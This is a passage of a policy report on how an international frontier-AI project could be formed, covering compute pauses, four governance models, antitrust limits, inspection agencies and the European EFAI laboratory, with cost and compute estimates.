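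Checking compliance is easier within one country. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, then use that version only for safety testing until a waiting period ends. The fingerprint would establish when the waiting period began, but the auditor would still need access to the company to check that nobody used the model early.

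An international pause is harder to check because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, since remote methods are still immature. Governments would have to arrange that access before a one-month pause began. For comparison, the IAEA made its first inspection about five years after its statute took effect.

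A pause could also remove the urgency that makes governments compromise. If AI stops improving, voters may lose interest and ministers may return to arguing about voting shares. Countries that are behind would have a reason to prolong the talks, because they could use the time to catch up, openly or in secret. AI companies would press their governments to let them resume development.

A fixed end date would help keep the pressure on, as long as everyone believed that development would restart. Governments could also make any extension depend on progress, for example by allowing another month only if the founders had signed interim terms and paid their first contributions.

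## Can a joint project still form once companies and states are ahead?

A pause would give governments time to negotiate, but the leading companies would still have the best models when it ended. A joint project would therefore have to ban these companies' frontier work, hire them, merge them or buy shares in them. Hiring one company looks most practical for governments that want real control, but the US would have to agree to share a technology in which its companies lead.

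### Who is ahead in December 2026

Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind the American leaders, and Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A new international laboratory would start behind companies in both countries.

The US government has no publicly known frontier project of its own. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which is meant to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, describes contributions from several federal agencies. The first year produced 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy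 Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Despite the mention of superintelligence in that title, these projects apply AI to science.

Genesis also depends on the companies that a government laboratory would have to compete with. In October, 11 companies promised its consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The chip designers Nvidia and AMD promised $1.5 billion of this, and OpenAI promised $200 million. Large research teams applying for a $293 million round of Genesis funding had to include a private partner. That whole round would cover chip rental for only one or two training runs of 10²⁶ operations, at $140–210 million each.

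The US government could probably take over frontier development faster than allies could negotiate a treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and gives the president some power over who receives essential supplies. If the government took most of the advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the companies would remain private. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

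President Trump has shown more interest in a government stake in the AI companies than in a government laboratory. In early June 2026 he talked of making Americans "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*), and he was still exploring the idea later that month (Hale 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). A stake would give the US government a financial reason to protect the companies' lead, which could make it less willing to share their technology with allies.

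### Four plans for dealing with the leaders

MAGIC, the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023, would replace the companies. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026, would hire one or more of them. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a "CERN for AI" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that would gradually merge the companies' frontier work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2025 proposal, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would keep the companies and spread their ownership across many countries.

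| Plan | What existing labs could bring forward | Who must consent | What would discourage leaving with the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | First operation, if it hires their staff | The US, China and any other state that can train large models | Secrecy rules, non-compete clauses, loss of chips |
| Intelsat for AGI | First operation and frontier capability | The US, eight allies and at least one leading company | Kill switches and a model split between founders |
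| CERN for AI | First operation and frontier capability | Several rival companies, the US and key allies; later China | Secrets divided among teams, a large lead in compute |
| Open global investment | Everything except political commitment | The companies, their owners and the US | Investors don't hold the technology; legal protections limit the host |

None of the plans would bring forward the first government commitment, and existing labs can't make governments ratify a treaty any faster.

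### Banning the competition

MAGIC would have a monopoly on all training above a compute limit, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggested setting at 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues later chose the same limit for their halt. Governments would order cloud companies to block larger runs, and runs above a second, lower threshold would need official monitoring and audits. Members would also track advanced chips and withhold them from countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

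Hausenloy and colleagues think each country could enforce the ban at home without new monitoring systems, because cloud companies already measure how much compute their customers use. This is less reassuring when a developer owns its data centres, as Google does, because the company would be monitoring its own use.

A successful ban would stop anyone else from training a better model, so MAGIC could catch up however slowly it worked. It might work very slowly, because its researchers would look for designs that are easier to understand than today's models. They would first try to match existing capabilities with a system they could prove safe, and if they couldn't prove it, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. People from existing labs could help MAGIC open sooner, but many of their methods would be of little use to it.

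Under one proposal, the US and a few other countries would ban large training runs at home first, then turn these bans into a treaty. The US would give up its lead before knowing whether China would join, and China would have to accept a ban while behind. Any country could join the treaty, but few would see the most sensitive research, so most members would give up frontier AI in return for a promised share of the benefits.

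MAGIC's security rules deal mainly with individuals. Researchers would work in separate groups on machines with no internet connection. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar projects after they left. But a government that quit the treaty could bring its scientists home and order them to continue their work. Other members could cut off its chips, though this would be a weak threat against the US, whose companies design most of them. Putting the laboratory in a neutral country such as Singapore, as the MAGIC proposal suggests, would at least keep the machines out of American hands.

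### Hiring a leading company

Intelsat for AGI would contract development to a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The contractor would already have researchers and a frontier model, so work could start soon after governments signed. Forethought's plan would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would speed up AI, but he thinks a large lead would be worth it because it would let the project pause at dangerous moments.

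Companies might like the larger runs, but the project would own the resulting models, so their investors would want a lot of money in return. Companies that lost the contract would be even worse off, since members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project. Choosing the contractor is a major decision that needs a two-thirds majority, so governments could easily spend months arguing about it.

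The eight allied founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would depend on ownership:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors | 23% |

Companies could invest but not vote. To be in good standing, a country outside the project would have to stop training frontier models and refrain from aggression such as cyber attacks on members.

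Major decisions would need the agreement of six of the nine founders as well as two-thirds of the votes. The founder rule protects allies much better than the two-thirds rule does. The eight allies would have only 15% of the votes between them, so under the two-thirds rule alone, they could all oppose a decision and still lose if enough other shareholders sided with the US.

The allies would be even weaker at the start. If the nine founders held all the voting shares issued so far, the US would have 52 out of 67, or 78%, and could reach two-thirds by itself. MacAskill's summary includes the founder rule, but his draft treaty leaves it out, so an ally that signed the draft could have no veto over anything.

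The draft is also only an interim arrangement. Permanent terms would follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Five years is a long time to wait if AI is improving quickly, and by then the US might see no reason to renegotiate.

The plan guards against an American takeover mainly by giving the founders kill switches and splitting the encrypted model among them. An ally that left would take only a useless fragment of the model.

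These measures protect the model better than the knowledge of how to train it, which the contractor's staff would still have. If the US seized the company, allies could shut down the data centres, but the US could train the model again with other chips and the same researchers. The shutdown would delay the US, perhaps by a few months, but not stop it.

Encryption protects a model less while it is running, because ordinary chips need a readable copy. Some chips have protected areas that should make theft harder, but Brundage wrote that these couldn't hold a full-size model. Governments should therefore test this protection before they rely on it in a treaty.

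### Merging the leading companies

Brundage thinks companies should secure their technology before they share it, because pooling their best methods in an insecure laboratory would make them easier to steal. His plan has four steps, which could overlap:

1. Companies and governments develop chips and data centres that are secure even against hostile states.
2. Companies test one another's models, share safety research and agree on rules for building more powerful AI.
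3. They combine compute, engineers and methods, and develop AI well beyond human level.
4. They distribute the benefits, including weaker versions of the AI.

Companies could start the first two steps while still competing, so the project could begin useful work early. It would reach frontier capability soon after they began combining their best models and methods in the third step.

Companies would pool their resources gradually to avoid one large and frightening commitment. One might contribute 1% of its compute, a rival would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. If they tripled their shares every three months, each would be contributing 81% after a year, though they would probably hesitate long before that. Brundage also suggests conditional commitments, which would bind each company only once enough others had signed.

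Brundage wants the US to lead from the beginning, joined by the other Five Eyes countries and the main chip-supplying countries, with some kind of partnership with the EU. China would have to join before long, partly because of its strength in AI and partly because of Taiwan's role in making chips. He admits that trust between the US and China is very low or non-existent, but hopes that an open and effective start on security would make Chinese membership possible.

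A company that left the project could take back its chips, but its rivals would still know the methods it had shared. Brundage would therefore divide the most valuable secrets among separate teams, so that anyone who left would know only part of the process. He worries that too much secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to trust the project. If so, the project might instead have to rely on having far more compute than anyone who left. That would work against a small defector but not against the US, which could take most of the compute with it.

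Members could also harm the project without leaving it. A country with a secret AI project might vote to slow the joint one so that its own could catch up. Brundage suggests giving some decisions to randomly chosen people who have no stake in a rival project. This might help with questions such as how much risk to accept, but governments would be reluctant to let such a panel decide anything that affected their security.

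### Would a merger be legal?

Brundage suspected that companies would need special permission to do some of this, because American antitrust law has no exception for safety. The companies have since been sued over something much more modest than a merger.

Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, six days after Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the US. They don't object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress for an exemption.

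The plaintiffs may struggle to show that public statements amounted to an agreement, but a signed contract to merge frontier research would plainly be one. The contract's supporters could still argue that the benefits outweighed the loss of competition.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman said companies didn't need to wait for one. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also thinks that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. These views are encouraging for Brundage's first two steps, since companies can design secure data centres or test one another's models and still compete.

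The third step would probably need a law. Regulators could promise not to sue, but that wouldn't stop private customers from doing so. Congress has arranged something similar before, when it created Comsat with telecommunications companies as joint shareholders. But few people in Washington seem willing to help AI companies cooperate:

- **The competition regulator.** Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both regulation and an exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving a personal opinion.
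- **The administration.** The title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* gives its view, which is that the companies want protection from competitors.
- **The Senate.** Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, Huamani reports.

Trump has also rejected the companies' calls for regulation, though he said he would form an AI task force. Intelsat for AGI has an advantage here because governments could hire one company without merging it with its rivals. Governments would still need new laws to stop the rivals from training frontier models.

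### Buying shares in the leaders

Governments could start investing in AI companies without building a laboratory or waiting for a treaty. Under Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares around the world. They would follow safety rules set by the host government, probably the US. Foreign governments could buy shares too, with each country limited to perhaps 20% of a company. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" because people can already buy shares in several large AI developers. He says he doesn't have very high conviction in it.

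The open global investment model saves time partly by requiring less government oversight. A government that owned 5% of a company would help fund it and share the profits, but wouldn't meaningfully oversee it. The model would create an international AI project only if several governments had enough votes to influence the main decisions.

They might not get those votes. In Bostrom's example, a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world might be able to buy class A shares, but classes B and C could be limited to citizens of countries that accept certain AI rules, and class C reserved for key parties. In a company with 999 class A shares and one class C share, the owner of the class C share could outvote everyone else. Bostrom says the numbers are illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but the founders of a successful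 company would have little reason to give theirs away.

He argues that even unequal investment would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude almost 96% of the world's people. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. The American project scores about 0.96, assuming that all Americans have equal stakes and nobody else has any. Global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and the share ownership figure ignores special voting shares, so it is a better measure of who would get the profits than of who would be in control.

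The companies and their owners would have to agree to sell, and the US would have to let foreigners buy. The US government already reviews foreign investment in sensitive companies, and it can block a purchase or limit what investors can learn. It would probably be strict about a company close to AGI. Bostrom also accepts that China and other rivals might buy shares and continue their own projects.

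Foreign investors would never have the technology, so they couldn't take it with them if they left. The greater danger is that the host government would seize the company once it became extremely valuable. Bostrom suggests protecting investors through treaties, foreign holding companies and data centres in several countries.

He also describes a kill switch that no single country could use alone. Each participating country would regularly send a coded message, and the data centres would run only while they received enough messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to stop sending to shut the data centres down. MacAskill doesn't say whether one founder could use its switch alone. MacAskill's plan would be safer with Bostrom's version, because otherwise one government could halt the whole project over an unrelated quarrel.

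### Would inspectors be more useful than a laboratory?

The most serious objection to a joint project is that it could give a few people enormous power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which the first project to build superintelligence quickly automates at least 99% of the economy, raises an army and disarms every other military power without bloodshed. This is speculative, as the note says, but anyone planning a project meant to have a monopoly on superintelligence has to take it seriously.

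Brundage replies that developers can work in one place without one group controlling what they build. More people would have to approve the most dangerous decisions, and the public would help set the rules for how the AI behaves. MacAskill adds that members of a coalition would insist on checks because each would fear the others. These are good reasons to prefer a coalition to a purely American project, but less convincing reasons to prefer it to several regulated companies, because competitors limit what any one company can do.

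A joint project could also be badly run. Bostrom doubts that a CERN for AGI could keep up with a company, and Brundage accepts that it might become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. Brundage would leave companies to do what they already do well, and would plan how to close the project if it failed. Hiring a company would keep governments out of daily engineering, but the governments would still have to agree on when to release each model.

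Security is another problem. Bostrom points out that an international laboratory would employ people from many countries, some of whom might have diplomatic protection. That matters little in particle physics, where CERN publishes its results, but one spy could do great harm in a frontier AI laboratory. On the other hand, Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. However, a government could give a private company that help without involving other countries.

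Some critics would rather have an inspection agency like the IAEA. They think the main problem is that nobody can make AI companies follow safety rules, and that more research won't solve this. Without a ban on outside development, a new laboratory would be one more competitor and probably a weak one. An agency could inspect the companies that already have the best models. It wouldn't need a frontier model of its own, and companies could keep their property. Altman and Hassabis have called for something similar.

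An agency would probably be quicker to set up, because governments could start with staff from the institutes that already test models. But it might take much longer to become effective, as the IAEA did. Supporters often want governments to agree on forbidden kinds of AI before creating the agency. The IAEA, by contrast, had existed for 11 years when the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968.

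Inspectors also couldn't give allies everything they want from a joint project. They might tell the Dutch government that an American model was dangerous, but they couldn't give the government access to the model or a vote on its use. They might also fail to recognise a secret project, as Baruch feared atomic inspectors would. They could reduce this risk by hiring people from the companies and using the companies' models.

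Governments may not have to choose between an inspection agency and a joint laboratory. MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would both need inspectors to enforce their limits on outside training. An agency that governments set up now could later do those inspections for a joint laboratory, and it would still be useful if they never built one.

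## How far have real multinational AI labs got?

Seven European governments launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026 without waiting for the US. EFAI is a joint laboratory that should open in the second quarter of 2027, and it is the closest that governments have come to an international AI project. It will have too few chips to compete with the leading companies at building today's kind of model, but its founders mainly want it to look for new kinds.

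### Eight years of "CERN for AI"

European researchers have wanted a laboratory like this since at least 2018. That year Holger Hoos, Morten Irgens and Philipp Slusallek started CLAIRE, a network of AI researchers that campaigned for a central facility comparable to CERN. The EU mostly responded by funding links between existing institutes.

In July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council modelled on CERN, as Science|Business later reported. By February 2025 she was applying the comparison to a different plan, InvestAI, which was meant to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres called "gigafactories". She described this partnership as "akin to a CERN for AI", according to EUbusiness.

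That description has some basis, since CERN also builds machines for visiting scientists to use. But a gigafactory would supply computing power to companies and researchers who develop their own models. Researchers had asked instead for a laboratory with its own staff and programme.

The European Commission's InvestAI announcement (2025) only promised the research council. The nearest thing to it so far is RAISE, which CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* describes as a distributed network with €107 million of EU money. In October 2026 the Commission began collecting pledges of models, data, software and computing time for RAISE. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the French AI company Mistral were among the first to contribute. RAISE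 mainly helps scientists use AI, so it is unlikely to produce a frontier model.

In late 2025, France, Germany and the Commission announced a plan for a real laboratory, the Frontier AI Initiative. It would be a non-profit with public and private money, and would "develop models that push the frontiers of AI". In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that supports the idea, expected it to launch in the first quarter of 2026. EFAI is probably the same project under a new name, since it has the same three founders, plus five more countries, and is also a non-profit. If so, it launched at least eight months late.

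| European effort | Main purpose | Money | Is it an international AI project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigafactories | Supply compute to companies and researchers | €10 billion of public money on offer | No, the users develop the models |
| RAISE | Help scientists use AI | €107 million, plus donated resources | No, it mostly supports other people's research |
| IPCEI-AI | Build up industrial AI in 19 countries | Over €10 billion | No, it supports industry |
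| EFAI | Research new kinds of AI in one laboratory | Over €1 billion, plus public computing time | Probably, if governments oversee the laboratory |

IPCEI-AI, described in *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026), has nearly three times as many member countries as EFAI and about ten times the money. A finance minister can defend it much more easily, because the money goes to European industry and some of it will presumably be spent in the minister's own country.

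### What the seven governments agreed

EFAI's founding countries are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. The Élysée describes EFAI as a non-profit laboratory for "open science", meaning it would share its results. It would take on research that pays off too slowly for venture capitalists and needs too much computing power for universities. The founders also want it to keep AI researchers in Europe and produce new companies.

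The first stage has more than €1 billion in funding. Private partners have promised €800 million of this over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, and the American chip designer AMD. EFAI's advisory committee includes the Polish computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

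The participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public computers. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. At the rental price of $2–3 an hour used earlier for Nvidia's H100, this would be worth $1–1.5 billion over the five years, or roughly €0.9–1.3 billion. That could be more than all the private money, but so far the governments have only said they plan to provide the computing time.

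EFAI is easy to confuse with a separate agreement from the same Paris summit. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that eight large European companies pledged to work together on AI projects. French President Emmanuel Macron and Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced the pledge the day after EFAI's launch.

### How much could EFAI train?

A year has 8,760 hours, so about 11,400 chips running continuously for a year would supply 100 million GPU-hours. Going by the figures in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026), that is about a ninth of the number planned for the smallest gigafactory the EU wants to build. Companies' frontier data centres are larger still. Elon Musk's Colossus site in Memphis already had about 200,000 chips in 2025, and AI companies have kept building since.

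| Facility | AI chips |
|---|---|
| EFAI's computing time, averaged over a year | 11,400 |
| Existing EU data centre, implied by McNeil's comparison | About 25,000 |
| Planned EU gigafactory | At least 100,000 |
| Colossus in 2025 | About 200,000 |

These comparisons are rough because chips differ in speed. EFAI will also use time on shared computers, so it might get 34,000 chips for four months and none for the rest of the year. That would suit a large training run better than 11,400 chips all year, provided enough of them were at one site.

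If the chips are as fast as H100s and run at 40% of their top speed, EFAI could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year. That is enough for one training run of 10²⁶ operations each year, which is more than most of the 2026 Claude models needed. But the run would use about 70% of EFAI's computing time and leave little for the experiments that come before it. Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will need 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, more than twice what EFAI could perform in five years.

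Older chips would make this worse. Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer that European researchers share, uses a version of Nvidia's A100, which is about a third as fast as an H100 for this work. On chips like those, EFAI would need more than two years of computing time for a single run of 10²⁶ operations.

EFAI's allocation is very generous for research, though. EuroHPC JU's *EWM* describes a European project on world models, which are AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. The project received 90,000 node-hours on Leonardo for six months. Each node has four GPUs, so that is 360,000 GPU-hours, and EFAI would get about 140 times as many in the same period.

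Earlier European collaborations have also produced much smaller models than the frontier companies have. According to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, EuroLLM-22B covers 24 EU languages and has 22 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has about a trillion. Smaller models can be cheaper to run, and EuroLLM's coverage of less widely spoken languages is useful, but neither is evidence that a European consortium can catch up.

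### How long has it taken?

EFAI's set-up time depends mostly on when one thinks it began.

| Starting point | Time to launch (December 2026) | Time to planned opening (April–June 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE's campaign, 2018 | About 8½ years | Nearly 9 years |
| Von der Leyen's promise, July 2024 | Nearly 2½ years | Just under 3 years |
| Frontier AI Initiative, late 2025 | About 1 year | About 1½ years |
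| EFAI's launch, December 2026 | None | 4–7 months |

As with CERN, the fairest date to count from is the first government commitment, which for EFAI came in late 2025. Von der Leyen had earlier promised a research council, not this laboratory. Even if the count starts with her promise, EFAI would open in under three years, faster than CERN, ITER, the Space Station or Intelsat reached first operation.

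EFAI has had an easier job than any of them because it doesn't have to build an accelerator or launch a satellite. A few dozen researchers with accounts on an existing supercomputer could meet the opening date given by Telecompaper, but they would still be a long way from having a frontier model.

EFAI also doesn't need a new treaty. Its planned legal form, an EDIC, already exists in EU law, and the Commission can approve one without ratification by seven parliaments. A coalition of, say, Canada, Japan and South Korea wouldn't have this advantage, because it has no equivalent of the Commission and would have to write its own rules.

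CFG wanted the Frontier AI Initiative to include partners such as Britain, Canada and Switzerland, which could offer money, researchers and computers. All seven of EFAI's founders are in the EU. That probably made the launch quicker, but it left out Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many of Europe's best AI researchers work.

### Is EFAI an international AI project?

EFAI should pass the funding test if the countries deliver the computing time they have planned, because several governments would then be paying for a large part of EFAI.

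Oversight is less certain. EU law requires member states to together hold most of the votes in an EDIC, however much money outsiders contribute. If the EDIC runs the laboratory, the seven governments will control it even though Schwarz Digits, AMD and the other private partners supply most of the money. But the EDIC might only supply computing time to a laboratory with its own board. In that case the governments would be more like the laboratory's suppliers than its owners, and EFAI would be closer to a subsidised research institute.

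Other cross-border laboratories have less government involvement. Kyutai, a research lab in Paris, has set up KE:SAI with the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany to do open research on world models and AI for the physical world, according to the Tübingen AI Center. A partnership like this between two research institutes can start without any diplomacy, which is a good reason to use one for a modest research programme.

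The definition also requires a project to develop advanced AI. EFAI will do so if its research succeeds, but it could meet the definition for years without building one of the world's best models.

### New directions or the frontier?

Telecompaper describes EFAI as a joint lab for "frontier AI models". The Élysée's account focuses more on going beyond large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated summary of a story by the news site FrenchWeb, gives models of the physical world as an example. EFAI's founders seem to care more about being at the frontier of future AI than about catching up with today's leading models.

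Some European scientists think they have an advantage here because they are more sceptical of language models than American companies are. Science|Business reports that several European funders are paying for alternatives they hope will overtake language models, which critics consider inefficient and unreliable. An American company that has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on one approach may well be slow to try another.

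This strategy also suits EFAI's budget. EFAI can't outspend its competitors, but its 11,400 chips let it test ideas at a scale that universities can't reach. If one of those ideas needs far less computing power than today's models, EFAI could catch up without a gigafactory.

However, the sceptics' case has become harder to make. Language models and the agents built on them improved so much in 2026 that Dwarkesh Patel and others brought their forecasts forward by years. World models may still prove better for robots, but EFAI would be betting against the approach that has recently worked best.

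Another problem is that if EFAI publishes a better architecture, American companies can train a larger version within months. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. EFAI's own researchers would understand a new method best and could start companies around it, but those companies would need a lot of chips quickly.

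CFG wanted the Frontier AI Initiative to do security-sensitive research in-house, including work with both civilian and military uses, and to protect it from espionage. A closed laboratory could keep a discovery to itself long enough to benefit from it, but would find it harder to recruit academics and share results between seven countries. EFAI's founders have instead chosen openness, which makes sense for basic research but would be a serious handicap if they later decided to compete at the frontier.

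### Could countries manage without the US or China?

Supporters of larger projects think these could reach the frontier by pooling resources. An Oxford-led group makes this case in the *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published in November 2025. The AI Alliance, a network of companies, universities and research bodies that IBM and Meta started in 2023, makes a similar claim for Project Tapestry, which it announced in May 2026. Others want an "Airbus for AI" to compete with American companies.

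Most of Project Tapestry's sponsors aren't governments, so it would be an international AI project only if several governments agreed to fund and oversee it. Like KE:SAI, it doesn't have to wait for a treaty. But a network of companies can't order anyone to build a power station or to give the project priority on public computers, and members with their own AI products might keep their best methods to themselves.

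In principle, Europe could pool enough compute. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips as fast as H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in three months, three times what most of the 2026 Claude models needed. All seven gigafactories together could perform about 2 × 10²⁷, enough for the larger model in Nesov's guess, and newer chips would perform more.

The gigafactories don't exist yet, though. Von der Leyen announced the fund in February 2025, and the Commission opened bidding 17 months later, in July 2026. It is offering €10 billion and hopes for €20 billion more from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) puts the money actually committed at about €1 billion. The companies that build the gigafactories will also want paying customers, so a joint project would have to outbid those customers or persuade governments to reserve chips for it.

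Communications of the ACM found similar uncertainty about InvestAI's private money. A group of about 70 companies, led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, had pledged €150 billion. The group declined an interview and gave no details beyond saying that investors stood ready. Such large pledges may include money that companies would have spent on AI anyway, so they are a poor guide to how much funding a joint laboratory could expect.

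#### Cost and talent

CFG, which supports a European laboratory, says the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold every year. At that rate, developing one in EFAI's fifth year would cost 150 times as much as in its first, but its private partners have promised a fixed €800 million. Such growth can't go on for long, and Kaplan's figures suggest that some frontier models are cheaper to train than people thought. Even so, staying at the frontier requires a budget that can grow, and parliaments are slow to provide one.

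High electricity prices matter less and wouldn't stop a laboratory of EFAI's size. McNeil reports that power in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the US and China. An H100 and its share of the cooling use roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so EFAI's chips would use about 140 million kilowatt-hours a year. At €0.15 per kilowatt-hour, that would cost €21 million, about a tenth of the cost of renting the chips. Europe's power grid could still delay a gigafactory.

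Hiring would be harder. EFAI's private money comes to €160 million a year. If it spent all of that on researchers and engineers who cost €500,000 each, it could employ 320 people, whereas the leading AI companies employ thousands. In 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, each more than half of EFAI's private money for a year.

EFAI can offer other things, such as academic freedom, the chance to publish and a job in Europe. These will attract some good researchers, especially those who think language models are a dead end. They are less likely to attract engineers who know how to run very large training jobs, and a project trying to catch up would need those engineers most.

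#### What Airbus suggests

Airbus shows that European governments can catch up with American companies if they fund a joint project for long enough. Britain, France and West Germany agreed to develop an airliner in September 1967. Britain pulled out in 1969, but the other two continued, and Airbus became a legal entity in December 1970. Its first airliner entered service in 1974. In 2003, 36 years after the original agreement, Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time.

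An airliner slightly worse than Boeing's can still sell because airlines like having a second supplier. An AI model a few months behind the best could also sell well, so an "Airbus for AI" might succeed as a business without reaching the frontier. It would then give Europe an alternative to American suppliers, but it wouldn't give European governments much influence over how companies build the most powerful systems.

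Airbus also makes dependence on American parts seem less serious, since its first airliner flew with General Electric engines. A European laboratory could likewise do good work with American chips if the US let it buy them. Europeans can't take that access for granted after the Biden administration's tiered limits on chip exports.

#### Political will

The governments behind Airbus supported it for decades, through many changes of leader. EFAI will face its first such change in the same quarter as its planned opening, when Macron, who hosted the launch, leaves office in May 2027. His successor couldn't cancel the private partners' €800 million but could easily provide less computing time than France has planned.

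European governments have funded AI, but they have spread the money across several programmes. IPCEI-AI's €10 billion is about ten times the cost of EFAI's first stage. Governments could move more of this money into a joint laboratory if they thought frontier AI mattered enough. For now, most prefer to support industry and let others build the best models.
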